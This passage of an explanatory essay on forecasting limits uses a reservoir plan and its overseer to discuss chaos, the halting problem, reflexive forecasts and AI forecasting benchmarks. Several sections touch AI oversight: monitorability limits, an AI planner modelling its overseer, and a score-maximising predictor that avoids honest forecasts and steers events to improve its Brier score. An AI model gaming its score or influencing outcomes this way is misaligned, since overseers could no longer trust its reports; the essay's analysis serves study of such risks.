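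They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that advance 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version had 9.3 days of useful skill and almost no fast growth of small errors. In the one-hour version, small errors grew much more as they do in a physics-based model, but useful skill lasted only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clean than the toy one because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps to cover a day, which gives it more chances to add its own mistakes.

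Another experiment shows how much smoother the learned atmosphere is than the real one. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to run the weather backward, and it stayed skillful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the matching forward network. In a physical simulation run backward, small errors grow out of control almost immediately.

The slow growth of small errors in AI models is therefore weak evidence that such errors matter little in the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim, however, suggest that small-scale errors may only weakly affect large patterns, in which case the AI models are missing little of importance. In 1972, Lorenz said the question would be settled by a valid demonstration that some forecasting method generally gives good day-to-day results two weeks or more ahead. Fitting a model to past weather doesn't meet that standard.

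The dispute over daily weather makes little difference for the reservoir. Even if forecast skill could last 33 days, a forecast made on 1 March would run out on 3 April.

### The town needs a season's water, not a daily forecast

The town needs enough water to arrive between March and August, and doesn't need to know the weather on 14 August. A total over months can be predictable when individual days are not. In his butterfly talk, Lorenz suggested that weekly rainfall totals might be predictable at ranges where whole weather patterns aren't. He also proposed that tiny disturbances don't change how often tornadoes occur, only the order in which they occur. If so, a butterfly can ruin the forecast for a particular day without changing the odds for the season.

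In 1975 he described a possible source of better seasonal odds. Sea surface temperature changes more slowly than the weather. If one pattern of ocean temperatures tends to bring drier weather than another, a forecaster who knows the current pattern can do better than the historical average for as long as the pattern lasts. But he presumed that the weather under any one pattern varies much more than the average weather differs between patterns.

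The reservoir plan depends on a seasonal total, and present conditions reveal something about that total even though nobody can forecast daily weather beyond two weeks. The town's 5% risk of a shortage is supposed to include all such clues already. To see how much they might contribute, take a second town that runs short in the driest 5% of summers, and suppose that ocean temperatures in March account for a fifth of the variance in its summer inflow. If inflow follows a bell curve, the risk rises to about 9% when those temperatures are one standard deviation from average in the direction that favors drought, and to about 20% when they are two. It falls to about 1% when they are one standard deviation in the other direction.

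Those differences could easily change the decision. An overseer with a limit of 10% would approve the plan in most years and reject it in the worst ones. But even at 20%, four summers out of five bring enough water, so the seasonal forecast changes $p^*$ without bringing it close to 1.

A total is also easier to predict when it is made up of many separate events. If storms arrive independently and a place averages 100 a season, the actual count will typically differ from that average by about 10%, compared with about 45% for a place that averages five. A seasonal total that depends on a few storms therefore keeps much of the uncertainty of the individual storms, as at Lake Mendocino, where the season's later storms never came.

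An overseer can therefore ask how much of the water the plan counts on has already fallen. If the snow in the mountains above the town holds enough water to refill the reservoir, most of the deciding fact exists on 1 March, and a survey crew can measure it. If the plan needs three more storms in April and May, the crew can't know whether the town will run short, even if it measures the snow perfectly.

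## Ask whether the outcome can be computed in time and whether a forecast would change it

An overseer could survey the snow, inspect the valve and read every line of the program that will operate the dam's gates, and still miss a failure. Even without chaos or a missing measurement, working out what these facts imply may take longer than the overseer has, or people may change their behavior once they hear the forecast.

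### A program that defeats its checker

The best-known limit on computation is the halting problem. Some programs finish, and others run forever, like one that keeps adding 1 to a number. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single program can tell, for every program and every input, which of the two will happen. The proof assumes that such a checker exists and then builds a program that it gets wrong:

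1. Suppose the checker takes any program and any input, and always answers correctly, either "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Write a second program, the contrarian. It takes the text of a program, asks the checker what that program does when its input is its own text, and then does the opposite. If the checker answers "stops", the contrarian loops forever. If the checker answers "runs forever", the contrarian stops.
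3. Give the contrarian its own text. If the checker answers "stops", the contrarian runs forever, and if the checker answers "runs forever", it stops. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes Rice's theorem as a generalization of this result. The theorem covers any property of a program's behavior, rather than its text, that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever open the dam's emergency gate. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its outputs disconnected and then opens the gate. The new program would open the gate exactly when P stops, so the checker could tell us whether any program stops, which Turing showed is impossible. The same construction works for other behaviors.

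Both theorems concern what a program will *ever* do. The town only needs to know what will happen by August, and an overseer could find that out by running the gate program for five months' worth of steps. But running it might take too long.

### When the only way to know is to run it

Many processes have shortcuts. For example, a formula gives the sum of the numbers from 1 to a million at once. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so the only way to learn the result is to go through the steps. His standard example is a grid of black and white cells in which a simple rule sets each cell's color from the three cells above it. When the first row has a single black cell, the column beneath that cell looks random, and Wolfram conjectured that nobody can find the color of the column's millionth cell much faster than by working through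 the rows.

Turing's argument also proves that a checker which is right about every program can't be much faster than running the programs. Suppose a checker could always tell, in far fewer than a million steps, whether a program will stop within a million steps. A contrarian program could run that checker on itself and still have time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker would be wrong.

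An irreducible process can still be easy to predict if a computer can run it faster than it happens in the world. A gate program that makes one decision an hour makes 3,672 decisions between 1 March and 1 August, and a laptop could run it through thousands of simulated summers in an afternoon. Irreducibility becomes a serious problem when the plan itself involves a lot of computing. If the plan is for a large AI system to spend the spring designing a repair, the overseer may have no way to learn the design on 1 March except by doing the same work first.

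This ignorance counts as reducible error, because the ideal reasoner behind $p^*$ has unlimited time. The better-predictor view is right that a faster overseer would do better, but some plans will involve more computing than any overseer can do before the deadline.

### Accept only plans the overseer can check

Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, argues that no monitor, human or AI, can reliably foresee some capabilities of advanced AI systems. His definition of monitorability requires accurate predictions for any input the system receives, which is much more than an overseer needs to review one plan.

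Turing and Rice showed that no checker can give the right answer about every program, but a checker can still answer correctly about many programs and return "can't tell" for the rest. If it returns "can't tell" for the contrarian, the overseer can reject the plan. The overseer will also reject some harmless plans this way, because any checker that never certifies a program that would open the gate must also fail to certify some programs that never would.

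Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, accepts that people can fully verify a simple program, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy studies the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he expects people to face it eventually. The theorems are a good reason to doubt that anyone could check whatever such a system might do, but a weak reason to doubt that it could submit a plan simple enough to check.

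AI has recently made many more programs practical to check. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries, work that used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project took a few weeks and started from existing tests that feed data into the libraries at 239 points. Claude proved that these test programs exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input under 64 MB. Ordinary testing could never establish this, because there are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs.

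Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof checker verified them. A proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check, so a simple overseer can supervise a much more capable prover without trusting it. The limits on the programs also matter, because a program with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many states. If it returns to an earlier state without new input, it will repeat itself forever. So in principle someone can always determine whether it stops, and Turing's theorem does not apply.

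The proofs cover only what their authors wrote into them. EconoTimes reports that they assume a single-threaded program on a modeled RISC-V chip with modeled Linux behavior, and that they do not show the libraries to be free of other bugs. A library that returned a wrong number without raising an error could pass. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove key security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the definition of "secure" and a description of how the processor behaves. In *The proof is in the spec*, published on the blog of a company that sells verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the right specification and assumptions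 becomes the bottleneck.

For the reservoir, a proof could show that the gate program never takes the water below a set level as long as the sensors work and inflow stays above some minimum. But the proof has to assume that minimum inflow, and the town is worried that inflow may fall below it.

### A person who wants to be unpredictable

People can behave like the contrarian program. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a person determined to defeat predictions of their choice can always do so. Suppose a farmer wants above all to do what the overseer does not expect, and knows everything the overseer knows, including how it makes forecasts. The overseer works out in private that the farmer will plant rice. The farmer repeats the calculation and plants beans, so keeping the forecast secret does not help. The argument doesn't require physical randomness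 or a gap in the overseer's knowledge.

The philosopher David Lewis and the biochemist Jane Richardson found a hidden assumption in Scriven's argument. *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) lists what the farmer needs, including enough time to finish the calculation, but how much time is enough depends on how much the overseer has. To predict the farmer, the overseer has to work through the farmer's reasoning, which includes a copy of the overseer's, and the farmer has to do the same in reverse. Either side might finish if it had enough extra time, but Scriven's argument requires both to have enough time at once, which may be impossible. If, for example, each side needs at least twice as long as the other has, they can't both finish.

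So a more capable overseer can escape Scriven's argument by computing more than the person it predicts can. It loses that advantage if it has to tell the farmer its forecast, because the farmer then doesn't have to calculate it. The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers similarly distinguish a predictor embedded in the universe it predicts from an observer outside that universe. An AI planner that can run a copy of its overseer is a more worrying opponent than the farmer. The overseer should have more computing power than such a planner, or reject any plan it can't check.

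### The farmers read the forecast

The town's forecast is self-defeating because farmers respond to it by planting thirstier crops, which makes it false, though most of them don't intend this. If the town corrects the forecast, the farmers react to the correction, and the new forecast is wrong too. For a time, this regress led people to think that correct public forecasts of social events might be impossible.

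Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a correct public forecast can exist if people's reactions are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. Let $F$ be the published forecast of how full the reservoir will be on 1 August, in percent, and suppose the actual level is

$$A(F) = 60 - 0.5F.$$

Each extra point in the forecast leads the farmers to use an extra half point of water. Suppose also that the town runs short below 35%. If the published forecast is 60%, the level the reservoir would reach if nobody responded to the forecast, the farmers draw it down to 30% and cause a shortage. If the published forecast is 40%, they use 20 points and leave the reservoir at 40%. The second forecast is correct because it accounts for the farmers' response.

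A drawing shows why continuity is enough here. Put the forecast on the horizontal axis and the actual level on the vertical, both from 0 to 100, and draw the diagonal on which the two are equal. At a forecast of 0 the response curve can't be below the diagonal, and at a forecast of 100 it can't be above it. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a correct forecast. (With many forecasts at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same idea to more dimensions.)

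The town can find this point by solving the equation instead of by trial and error. In the example, repeated corrections happen to work, going from 60 to 30, 45, 37.5 and so on toward 40. If the farmers reacted more strongly, so that $A(F) = 90 - 1.25F$, the corrections would go from 60 to 15, 71.25 and then about 1, swinging further each time. Yet 40 would still be a correct forecast, and solving the equation would still find it. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani complained that the philosopher Roger Buck had missed the difference between the two methods. He took them to mean that the forecaster eventually catches up with the public after a series of falsified forecasts.

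Now suppose that the farmers' bank lends money for crops that need a lot of water only if the town forecasts a reservoir level of at least 40%. If the town does forecast 40% or more, the farmers get the loans and draw the reservoir down to 25%. If it forecasts less, they get no loans and the reservoir stays at 55%. Every number the town could publish is therefore wrong. Publishing a probability instead doesn't necessarily help, since the bank could apply a cutoff to that too.

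The overseer can still know exactly what will happen after each announcement. The farmers' response is therefore not an unresolved fact in this case, and a capable overseer can prevent the shortage. It can't publish a single number that comes true, but it could persuade the bank to lend on a sliding scale, or the town could keep the forecast to itself.

Sharp jumps also tend to shrink when many people decide separately. If 200 farmers each have a different cutoff and together account for the 30 points, each moves the level by only 0.15 points, and at least one possible forecast will be off by no more than that. But the decisions of farmers who trade with each other may not average out this way. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in a well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class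 of data.

### When a forecast makes itself true

A forecast can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose residents who hear of a likely shortage fill every tank they own and drain the reservoir. If the town announces a probability $q$ of a shortage, let the actual probability be

$$f(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.$$

Only an announcement of 50% matches the risk that results from it. If residents reacted more abruptly, several forecasts could be correct, some calm and some alarming, and a forecaster who aimed only for accuracy would have no reason to choose a calm one.

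Forecasts like these also weaken the case for using the Brier score to reward honesty. That case assumed that the forecast does not affect the irreducible error, but here it does. Announcing 50% gives an expected score of 0.25. Announcing 0% makes the real risk 20%, so the forecast is false, but its expected score is 0.2, which is better because lower scores are better. Announcing 100% makes the real risk 80% and also scores 0.2. A predictor that chose its announcements to get the best score would avoid the only honest one, and it would score equally well whether it produced a 20% or an 80% chance of a shortage.

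Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* studies AI forecasters in this position. A stop-gradient is a training technique that adjusts the forecast as if it had no influence on the outcome. This removes the incentive to steer events and leads to forecasts that match the outcomes they help produce. Bengio and colleagues' predictor rests on the same principle. A trusted predictor therefore needs more than a good scoring rule, because a system whose only goal is a good score would still have a reason to influence the town.

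### Opponents who learn from each other

In the farmers' case, the overseer knows how people respond. In other cases, it may have to learn this from people who are also learning about the overseer. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that even perfectly rational players may never learn to predict one another.

Foster and Young use matching pennies as their example. Each day, A and B each choose heads or tails. A wins a prize from B if the coins match, and B wins one from A if they don't. If the prize is always a dollar, both should choose at random with equal odds. Each can then predict the odds of the other's next move, but not the move itself. Foster and Young next replace the dollar with an ice cream cone, a milkshake, a Coke or a bag of chips, depending on which sides the players choose, and neither player knows how much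 the other likes each prize.

Suppose A looks at past play, expects B to choose tails, and so chooses tails. But if B is also a good predictor, B expects this and chooses heads, so A's prediction is wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them is choosing at random. A rational player does that only when heads and tails are equally good for them. If B thinks there is a 12.7% chance that A will choose heads, B's preferences would have to make the two choices equally good at exactly that figure, and the chance of that is zero. This argument assumes that players care only about today's prize, but Foster and Young prove the result for players who plan ahead too.

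Their theorem covers two-player games in which one side's gain is roughly the other's loss and the players have to randomize their moves to avoid being exploited. Each player's payoffs include small random differences that only that player knows, and the players learn only by watching what the other does. Under these conditions, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other. The result holds whatever the players believe at the start and however they learn. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had earlier proved that players do learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some chance, however small, to the strategies their opponents actually use. John Nachbar replied that in games like these, it is hard to find any plausible beliefs that meet this condition.

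The same situation could arise at the reservoir if a thief pumps from one of two canals each night and an inspector can guard only one. The theorem already assumes perfect rationality, so it would still apply to a more intelligent inspector, but it might not apply to one with more information. An inspector who knew what each canal was worth to the thief could work out the odds of the thief choosing each one, though not which one the thief would choose tonight. The proof also relies on players who always take the better option, however slight the advantage. Real thieves are less exact, so they may be easier to predict.

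An overseer who only watches is in a better position. Foster and Young note that an outside observer may see regular patterns in the players' average behavior even while the players fail to predict each other. The town mainly needs to know how much water it will lose over the summer, and the overseer may be able to estimate that total well without predicting what happens on any particular night.

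### Knowledge nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He wrote that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could state a future discovery today would already have made it. Nobody can therefore predict the parts of history that depend on new knowledge. Popper applied this to calculating machines as well as people, since no predictor can work out its own future results before it reaches them. According to Takács, Popper had already argued in 1950 that self-prediction is impossible, using Kurt Gödel's work in logic.

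The argument depends on the discovery being new to the predictor, but a more capable overseer can often make the discovery earlier. Suppose the repair plan uses a new sealant, and in July a laboratory finds that it leaches a poison, so the town has to shut off its water. The sealant's chemistry was the same on 1 March, so a better chemist might have predicted the leaching from the formula, or a test might have revealed it. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude found bugs that had been in code for years without anyone detecting them.

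Other discoveries need an experiment that nobody can finish by 1 March, or depend on what researchers choose to study next. No overseer can say in advance what these discoveries will be, but one may still be able to estimate how likely they are. If regulators have withdrawn one in fifty new sealants within a year of approval, an overseer can include that risk in its estimate without knowing which chemical will cause the problem.

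## Estimate how much a stronger predictor would help

An overseer can estimate the risk from a new sealant or a dry summer, but the estimate may be poor. If the town runs short after the overseer called a shortage unlikely, the council will want to know whether to pay for a stronger predictor, install more instruments, or accept that some shortages will be unexpected. One shortage isn't enough evidence to decide, so the overseer needs a record of many similar plans and has to experiment with the forecasts.

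### Change one thing at a time

The overly cautious overseer described earlier gave every reservoir plan a 20% chance of a shortage, and its average score was 0.07. The overseer can start by giving a stronger predictor the files on 1,000 such plans, exactly as they stood on 1 March. If that predictor states 5% for every plan, the average falls to 0.0475. Both had the same information, so the difference of 0.0225 came from the overseer's poor reasoning.

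The overseer can then keep the stronger predictor and add information. Suppose soil readings show very dry ground above 100 of the reservoirs. This divides the plans as the spring rain did earlier, into 100 with a 41% risk and 900 with a 1% risk. The average error again falls by 0.0144, to 0.0331, and that part of the error came from readings missing from the files.

It can also repeat the forecasts at later dates. If they hardly improve during March, then improve sharply once the April storms have arrived or failed to arrive, the outcome probably depended on the storms. This is weaker evidence, because a later forecast may also improve because somebody measured something that was there all along.

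All of these tests require keeping hindsight out of the files. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, show how much work that takes. They asked eight AI models 287 questions about events that were still open on 1 July 2026, a date after the models' training data ended. Each model answered with no search tool, with an archive of news and Wikipedia pages from before that date, with live web search, and with both. For the web searches, another AI model checked whether each page contained later information, without seeing the question or the answer, and withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. (Some of the question writing was less careful, since the outcomes were already visible.)

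Both the predictor and the information mattered. When all eight models could search the same archive, the weakest had a Brier score of about 0.245, hardly better than the 0.25 for always predicting 50%, and the strongest had about 0.180. Access to both the archive and the web lowered Kimi K3's score from about 0.236 to 0.183. But Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate model without search, read less than one page per question when it could search, and its score improved much less. Adding information to the files can therefore seem to help little because the predictor didn't read them.

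*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) measures the effect of time by comparing prediction market prices with prices for the same questions ten days later. Prediction markets let people bet on events, so their prices serve as forecasts. Over 3,175 questions, the average Brier score fell from 0.0843 to 0.0767, so ten days of news and further trading removed about 9% of the error.

### Retweets and school grades

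Social scientists often report $R^2$, the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains. It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than always predicting the average. For yes-or-no outcomes, it equals one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the score from always predicting the overall rate. Even the best forecast possible from the available information can have a low $R^2$. In the reservoir example, the predictor that gives 5% for every plan has an $R^2$ of 0, although nobody could do better with those files. With the soil readings, $R^2$ rises to about 0.30.

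Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how many times people would retweet a link on Twitter. They had 852 million tweets from February 2015, trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. They tried several kinds of model, kept the best, and then varied the information it received:

- Facts about the content alone gave an $R^2$ below 0.05.
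- Basic facts about the person who posted the link, such as the number of followers, gave almost 0.2.
- Adding how often people had retweeted that person before gave 0.42, or 0.48 on the 183 million tweets for which every kind of data was available.

An earlier study had reached about 0.34, so better data and models helped. But the person's past success alone predicted almost as well as all the features combined, and Martin and colleagues suspected that much of the remaining variation was luck. That is a reasonable guess, but the features they added may all have missed the same factor.

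To measure how much luck limits prediction, they simulated a network of 7 million accounts in which each post spread from one account to the next with a fixed probability. They ran 1,000 cascades from each combination of starting account and infectiousness, 8 billion in all. When every post was equally infectious, someone who knew the infectiousness and the starting account could reach an $R^2$ of at most 0.93. When infectiousness varied from post to post by about 15%, the limit fell to 0.60, even for someone who knew each post's exact infectiousness, probably because more infectious posts produce larger cascades whose sizes vary more.

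The simulation shows how unpredictable retweets would be if each person's choice were like a coin toss, but it can't show that real choices are like that. A follower who doesn't pass on a joke may be asleep or have already seen it, and someone with enough data could know this in advance.

Martin and colleagues also warn about studies that report much better results by "peeking", or forecasting something's final size after it has started to grow. A film's opening weekend predicts its total earnings well, but someone deciding whether to make the film doesn't have that figure yet. The overseer on 1 March also has to decide before any early results exist.

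Giving many predictors the same data is a better test of what a stronger predictor adds. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, did this with data from a study that had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000. They gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected up to the child's ninth year. The teams also saw six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction, for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest.

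The best $R^2$ was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The teams used many different methods, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, and combining them helped little. The size of the error depended much more on the family than on the method. (The scores for yes-or-no outcomes are hard to compare with each other, as *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out, partly because eviction affected only 6% of the families in the training data and layoffs affected 21%.)

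All the teams learned from the same few thousand families, so their results don't establish how well a predictor could do with those variables. Data on many more families might have reduced the error even with the same variables. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) calculates that even 1,000 variables and their pairwise combinations would give a model 500,500 quantities to estimate. Each added variable makes the relationships harder to learn from the same number of families.

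Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to find out what the best algorithm had missed. They included many families whose child's grades had turned out far better or worse than predicted. The main interviewer didn't know the prediction or the result. Some of the causes they found came after the data collection at age nine. A girl they call Bella began to struggle at school after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75, because in the one term that counted he attended online school from the basement and played video games.

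Other causes existed earlier, but the survey missed them. Lola did better than predicted, and the survey hadn't recorded the neighbor who got her ready for school each morning or the grandparents who gave her a stable address. Hennessey did much worse than predicted. Her relationship with her mother was violent, but the lowest answer the survey offered, which she gave at nine, was "not very close."

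Lundberg and colleagues call all four cases irreducible error because better use of the recorded variables would not have removed it. Lola's and Hennessey's cases are reducible for an overseer who could have asked more questions when the children were nine. But the interviews don't show that a longer survey would have fixed the forecasts. Once people know how a life turned out, they can usually find something that seems to explain it, and plenty of children with helpful neighbors get poor grades. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that they thought would have made a large difference.

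### Can anyone know that the limit has been reached?

Yan and Rahal object to calling an outcome unpredictable on evidence like this, and theirs is the best argument for the better-predictor view. They split the gap between a forecast and the truth into parts. Let $x_{obs}$ and $y_{obs}$ be the inputs and outcomes that researchers recorded, and $x_{true}$ and $y_{true}$ what they would have recorded with perfect measurement of all the right things. Let $f(x \mid y)$ be the prediction from inputs $x$ by a model trained on outcomes $y$, and $f^*$ the true relationship. Then

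$$
\begin{aligned}
y_{true} ={}& f(x_{obs} \mid y_{obs}) \\
&+ [f(x_{true} \mid y_{obs}) - f(x_{obs} \mid y_{obs})] \\
&+ [f(x_{true} \mid y_{true}) - f(x_{true} \mid y_{obs})] \\
&+ [f^*(x_{true}) - f(x_{true} \mid y_{true})] + \varepsilon.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the current prediction. The second is the gain from better inputs, such as the soil readings or a flow gauge that doesn't read 3% too high. The third is the gain from better records of past outcomes, which would matter if, for example, the town had logged only the shortages that led to an official emergency. The last line contains the gain from a better model and $\varepsilon$, the part that is truly random.

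A researcher can measure only the total error, not $\varepsilon$ separately, and can't know what data will become available. Yan and Rahal mention epigenetic data (on chemical changes that affect how genes work), which only recently became practical to collect. *Large language models predict cognition and education* gives another example, using AI to analyze essays by people born in Britain in 1958. The essays predicted the writers' cognition and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. A researcher who had only ordinary survey answers might have attributed some of that predictable variation to chance.

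They are right that a forecasting record alone can't prove a failure was undetectable. If the best predictor so far averages 0.0331 on the reservoirs, the irreducible error is probably no larger than that, but it could be zero. Each improvement lowers this upper limit, but failed attempts to improve can't show that the irreducible error is above zero. Proving that a failure was undetectable requires an argument about how the outcome arises, such as one based on how small errors grow in the atmosphere.

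But for the same reason, nobody can show that the better-predictor view is true in general. Yan and Rahal define $x_{true}$ as the perfect choice from a "possibly uncountable, infinite collection of features in the universe". Whenever every forecaster misses a shortage, a supporter of the view can say that one of those features was missing. Since no result could count against the view, the lack of a refutation doesn't support it. Successes are evidence, but only about similar cases. If a predictor finds cracked valves, it proves that those failures were reducible, but not whether failures caused by the dry summer were. Yan and Rahal don't claim more than this, and they ask researchers to be tentative about how predictable things are.

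Yan and Rahal's equation also doesn't limit the perfect data to what existed when the prediction was made. A perfect set of inputs for Bella's grades at 15 would include her father's death, but nobody could have recorded it when she was nine. Yan and Rahal do say that the random part depends on the time to the event, since it is easier to predict someone's vote in the next election than in the one three elections away. It also depends on the question, because it is easier to predict whether someone will have a child than when. An overseer therefore has to ask the narrower question of how well anyone could predict this outcome with data that existed on 1 March.

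### AI forecasters catch up with people

Recent AI forecasting contests give some evidence of how quickly reducible error can disappear. Metaculus measured the 20-point gap of 2025 by comparing a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on 93 questions. It chose the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on these 93 couldn't get a bot onto the team. The 95% interval for the gap ran from 11.41 to 28.63 points. Roughly speaking, the bots gave 18% less probability than the professionals to what happened. The gaps in the three previous contests were 11.3, 8.9 and 17.7 points, with no sign that the bots were catching up.

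In spring 2026 the professional team led the bot team by 1.25 points on 99 questions, with an interval from a professional lead of 4.87 to a bot lead of 2.37. Metaculus warns that this doesn't prove the two teams were equal. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Wilson reported that the summer contest also ended in a statistical tie. The questions changed each time, but the drop in the professionals' lead from 20 points to about 1 is too large for the choice of questions to explain.

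Better reasoning and better information have both improved AI forecasting. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small AI model on about 52,000 questions generated from news stories, after which it matched much larger commercial models. Giving it relevant news articles also improved its forecasts a lot, even though the articles excluded the last month before each answer was due. Chandak and colleagues believe there is a limit to how well social events can be predicted, but say nobody yet knows where it is.

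In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records, and ForecastBench is the institute's public test of AI forecasters. The institute could not statistically distinguish several AI systems from the superforecasters, and a system from Cassi AI ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets. The institute cautioned that the human forecasts dated from 2024, that the statistical adjustment needed to compare them with newer AI forecasts grows less reliable with time, and that many of the error ranges overlapped.

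*Not So Fast* is a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services. It objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise. It also suggests that some AI systems were mostly copying market prices. The test shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

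Dominus compared the forecasts with the prices the forecasters had seen. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were clearly worse than the price, and none was clearly better after a correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. The institute had also run its own AI models on the same questions with and without the price. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 71 by repeating the price unchanged.

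Any forecaster that does worse than a market price given in its own instructions has made a reducible error. A better predictor could therefore have helped most of the entrants on these questions, at least until they matched the price. Forecasters may also be able to beat the price, but it is less clear by how much. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on decisions by the US central bank, but its main example is weak. They gave a 100% chance to an interest rate cut in September 2025 when the market was in the low 90s, and being right in that case improves the Brier score by less than 0.01 over the market's.

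AI models can also forecast about as well as a prediction market without seeing its prices. Wang and colleagues blocked the known prediction-market sites and compared their models with the market on 54 questions. Every model did worse than the market without search, but with search the leading models did about as well, and the best three scored slightly higher. Fifty-four questions are too few to rank them, but copying market prices can't easily explain the result.

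### What a tie can and can't show

If people and machines forecast equally well, both may have reached the limit of what anyone could know, or both may be missing the same information. The machines read much the same news as professional forecasters, so if a valve is cracked and no reporter has looked at it, neither group will learn about the crack.

It helps to check whether the tied forecasters agree with each other. Let one state a probability $a$ and the other $b$, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average of their forecasts has the Brier score

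$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-y\right)^2 = \frac{(a-y)^2+(b-y)^2}{2}-\frac{(a-b)^2}{4}.$$

The last term is never negative, so the average of the two forecasts always scores at least as well as the two forecasters do on average. If both forecasters score 0.20 over many questions and always differ by 20 percentage points, the average of their forecasts scores 0.19. Neither forecaster was at the limit, because averaging the forecasts they had already made gives a better score.

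The Metaculus teams were in this position in spring 2026. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the two teams were nearly equal overall. Since they still disagreed on particular questions, some reducible error must have remained. The 160 teams that studied the families mostly agreed with each other, and combining their forecasts helped little. That pattern fits both a real limit on prediction and a shared lack of data.

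Wang and colleagues looked directly for shared failures. On 76 of their 287 questions, the models on average did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, with or without search. An ideal forecaster would also do worse on many questions, so this result need not mean that the models share a large blind spot. If the less likely outcome of every question had a 25% chance, even perfect forecasts would do worse than the constant forecast on about a quarter of the questions.

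The models' search records are more informative than the count. In one case, models applied one coin's production schedule to a different coin, an error that better reasoning would have avoided. In another, published forecasts overestimated a film's opening weekend, and searching only turned up more of the same forecasts. One film isn't enough to tell whether a stronger predictor would have recognized that the forecasts were too high or whether the result was unpredictable.

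### Short questions and long plans

Most of these contests ask about events weeks or months away. For many questions, little changes in that time, so a forecaster can do well by expecting things to stay as they are. In the second-quarter contest of 2025, the answer to 80% of the yes-or-no questions was "no". On ForecastBench, half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. A plan that takes years leaves much more time for events like the death of Bella's father.

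A stronger predictor may forecast worse than a weaker one over long periods, even if it forecasts better over short ones. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave 29 AI models data from the early weeks of 1,339 measles outbreaks in the United States between 1928 and 1962 and asked how many cases would follow. Two weeks ahead, the more capable models tended to forecast better, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between general capability and accuracy. Twenty weeks ahead, about the wait from 1 March to the middle of July, they tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.41.

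The cause was the upper end of the forecasts. Each model gave a number that cases were forecast to have only a 10% chance of exceeding. The more capable models detected the accelerating growth and raised that number to follow it. Most outbreaks then peaked and declined, which left the number far too high. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in forecasts of COVID-19 cases, house prices before the 2008 crash and extreme inflation. In forecasts of Brazilian inflation, one model mentioned that a currency reform might stop the rise, but it extrapolated the trend anyway and gave a middle estimate about seven million times too high.

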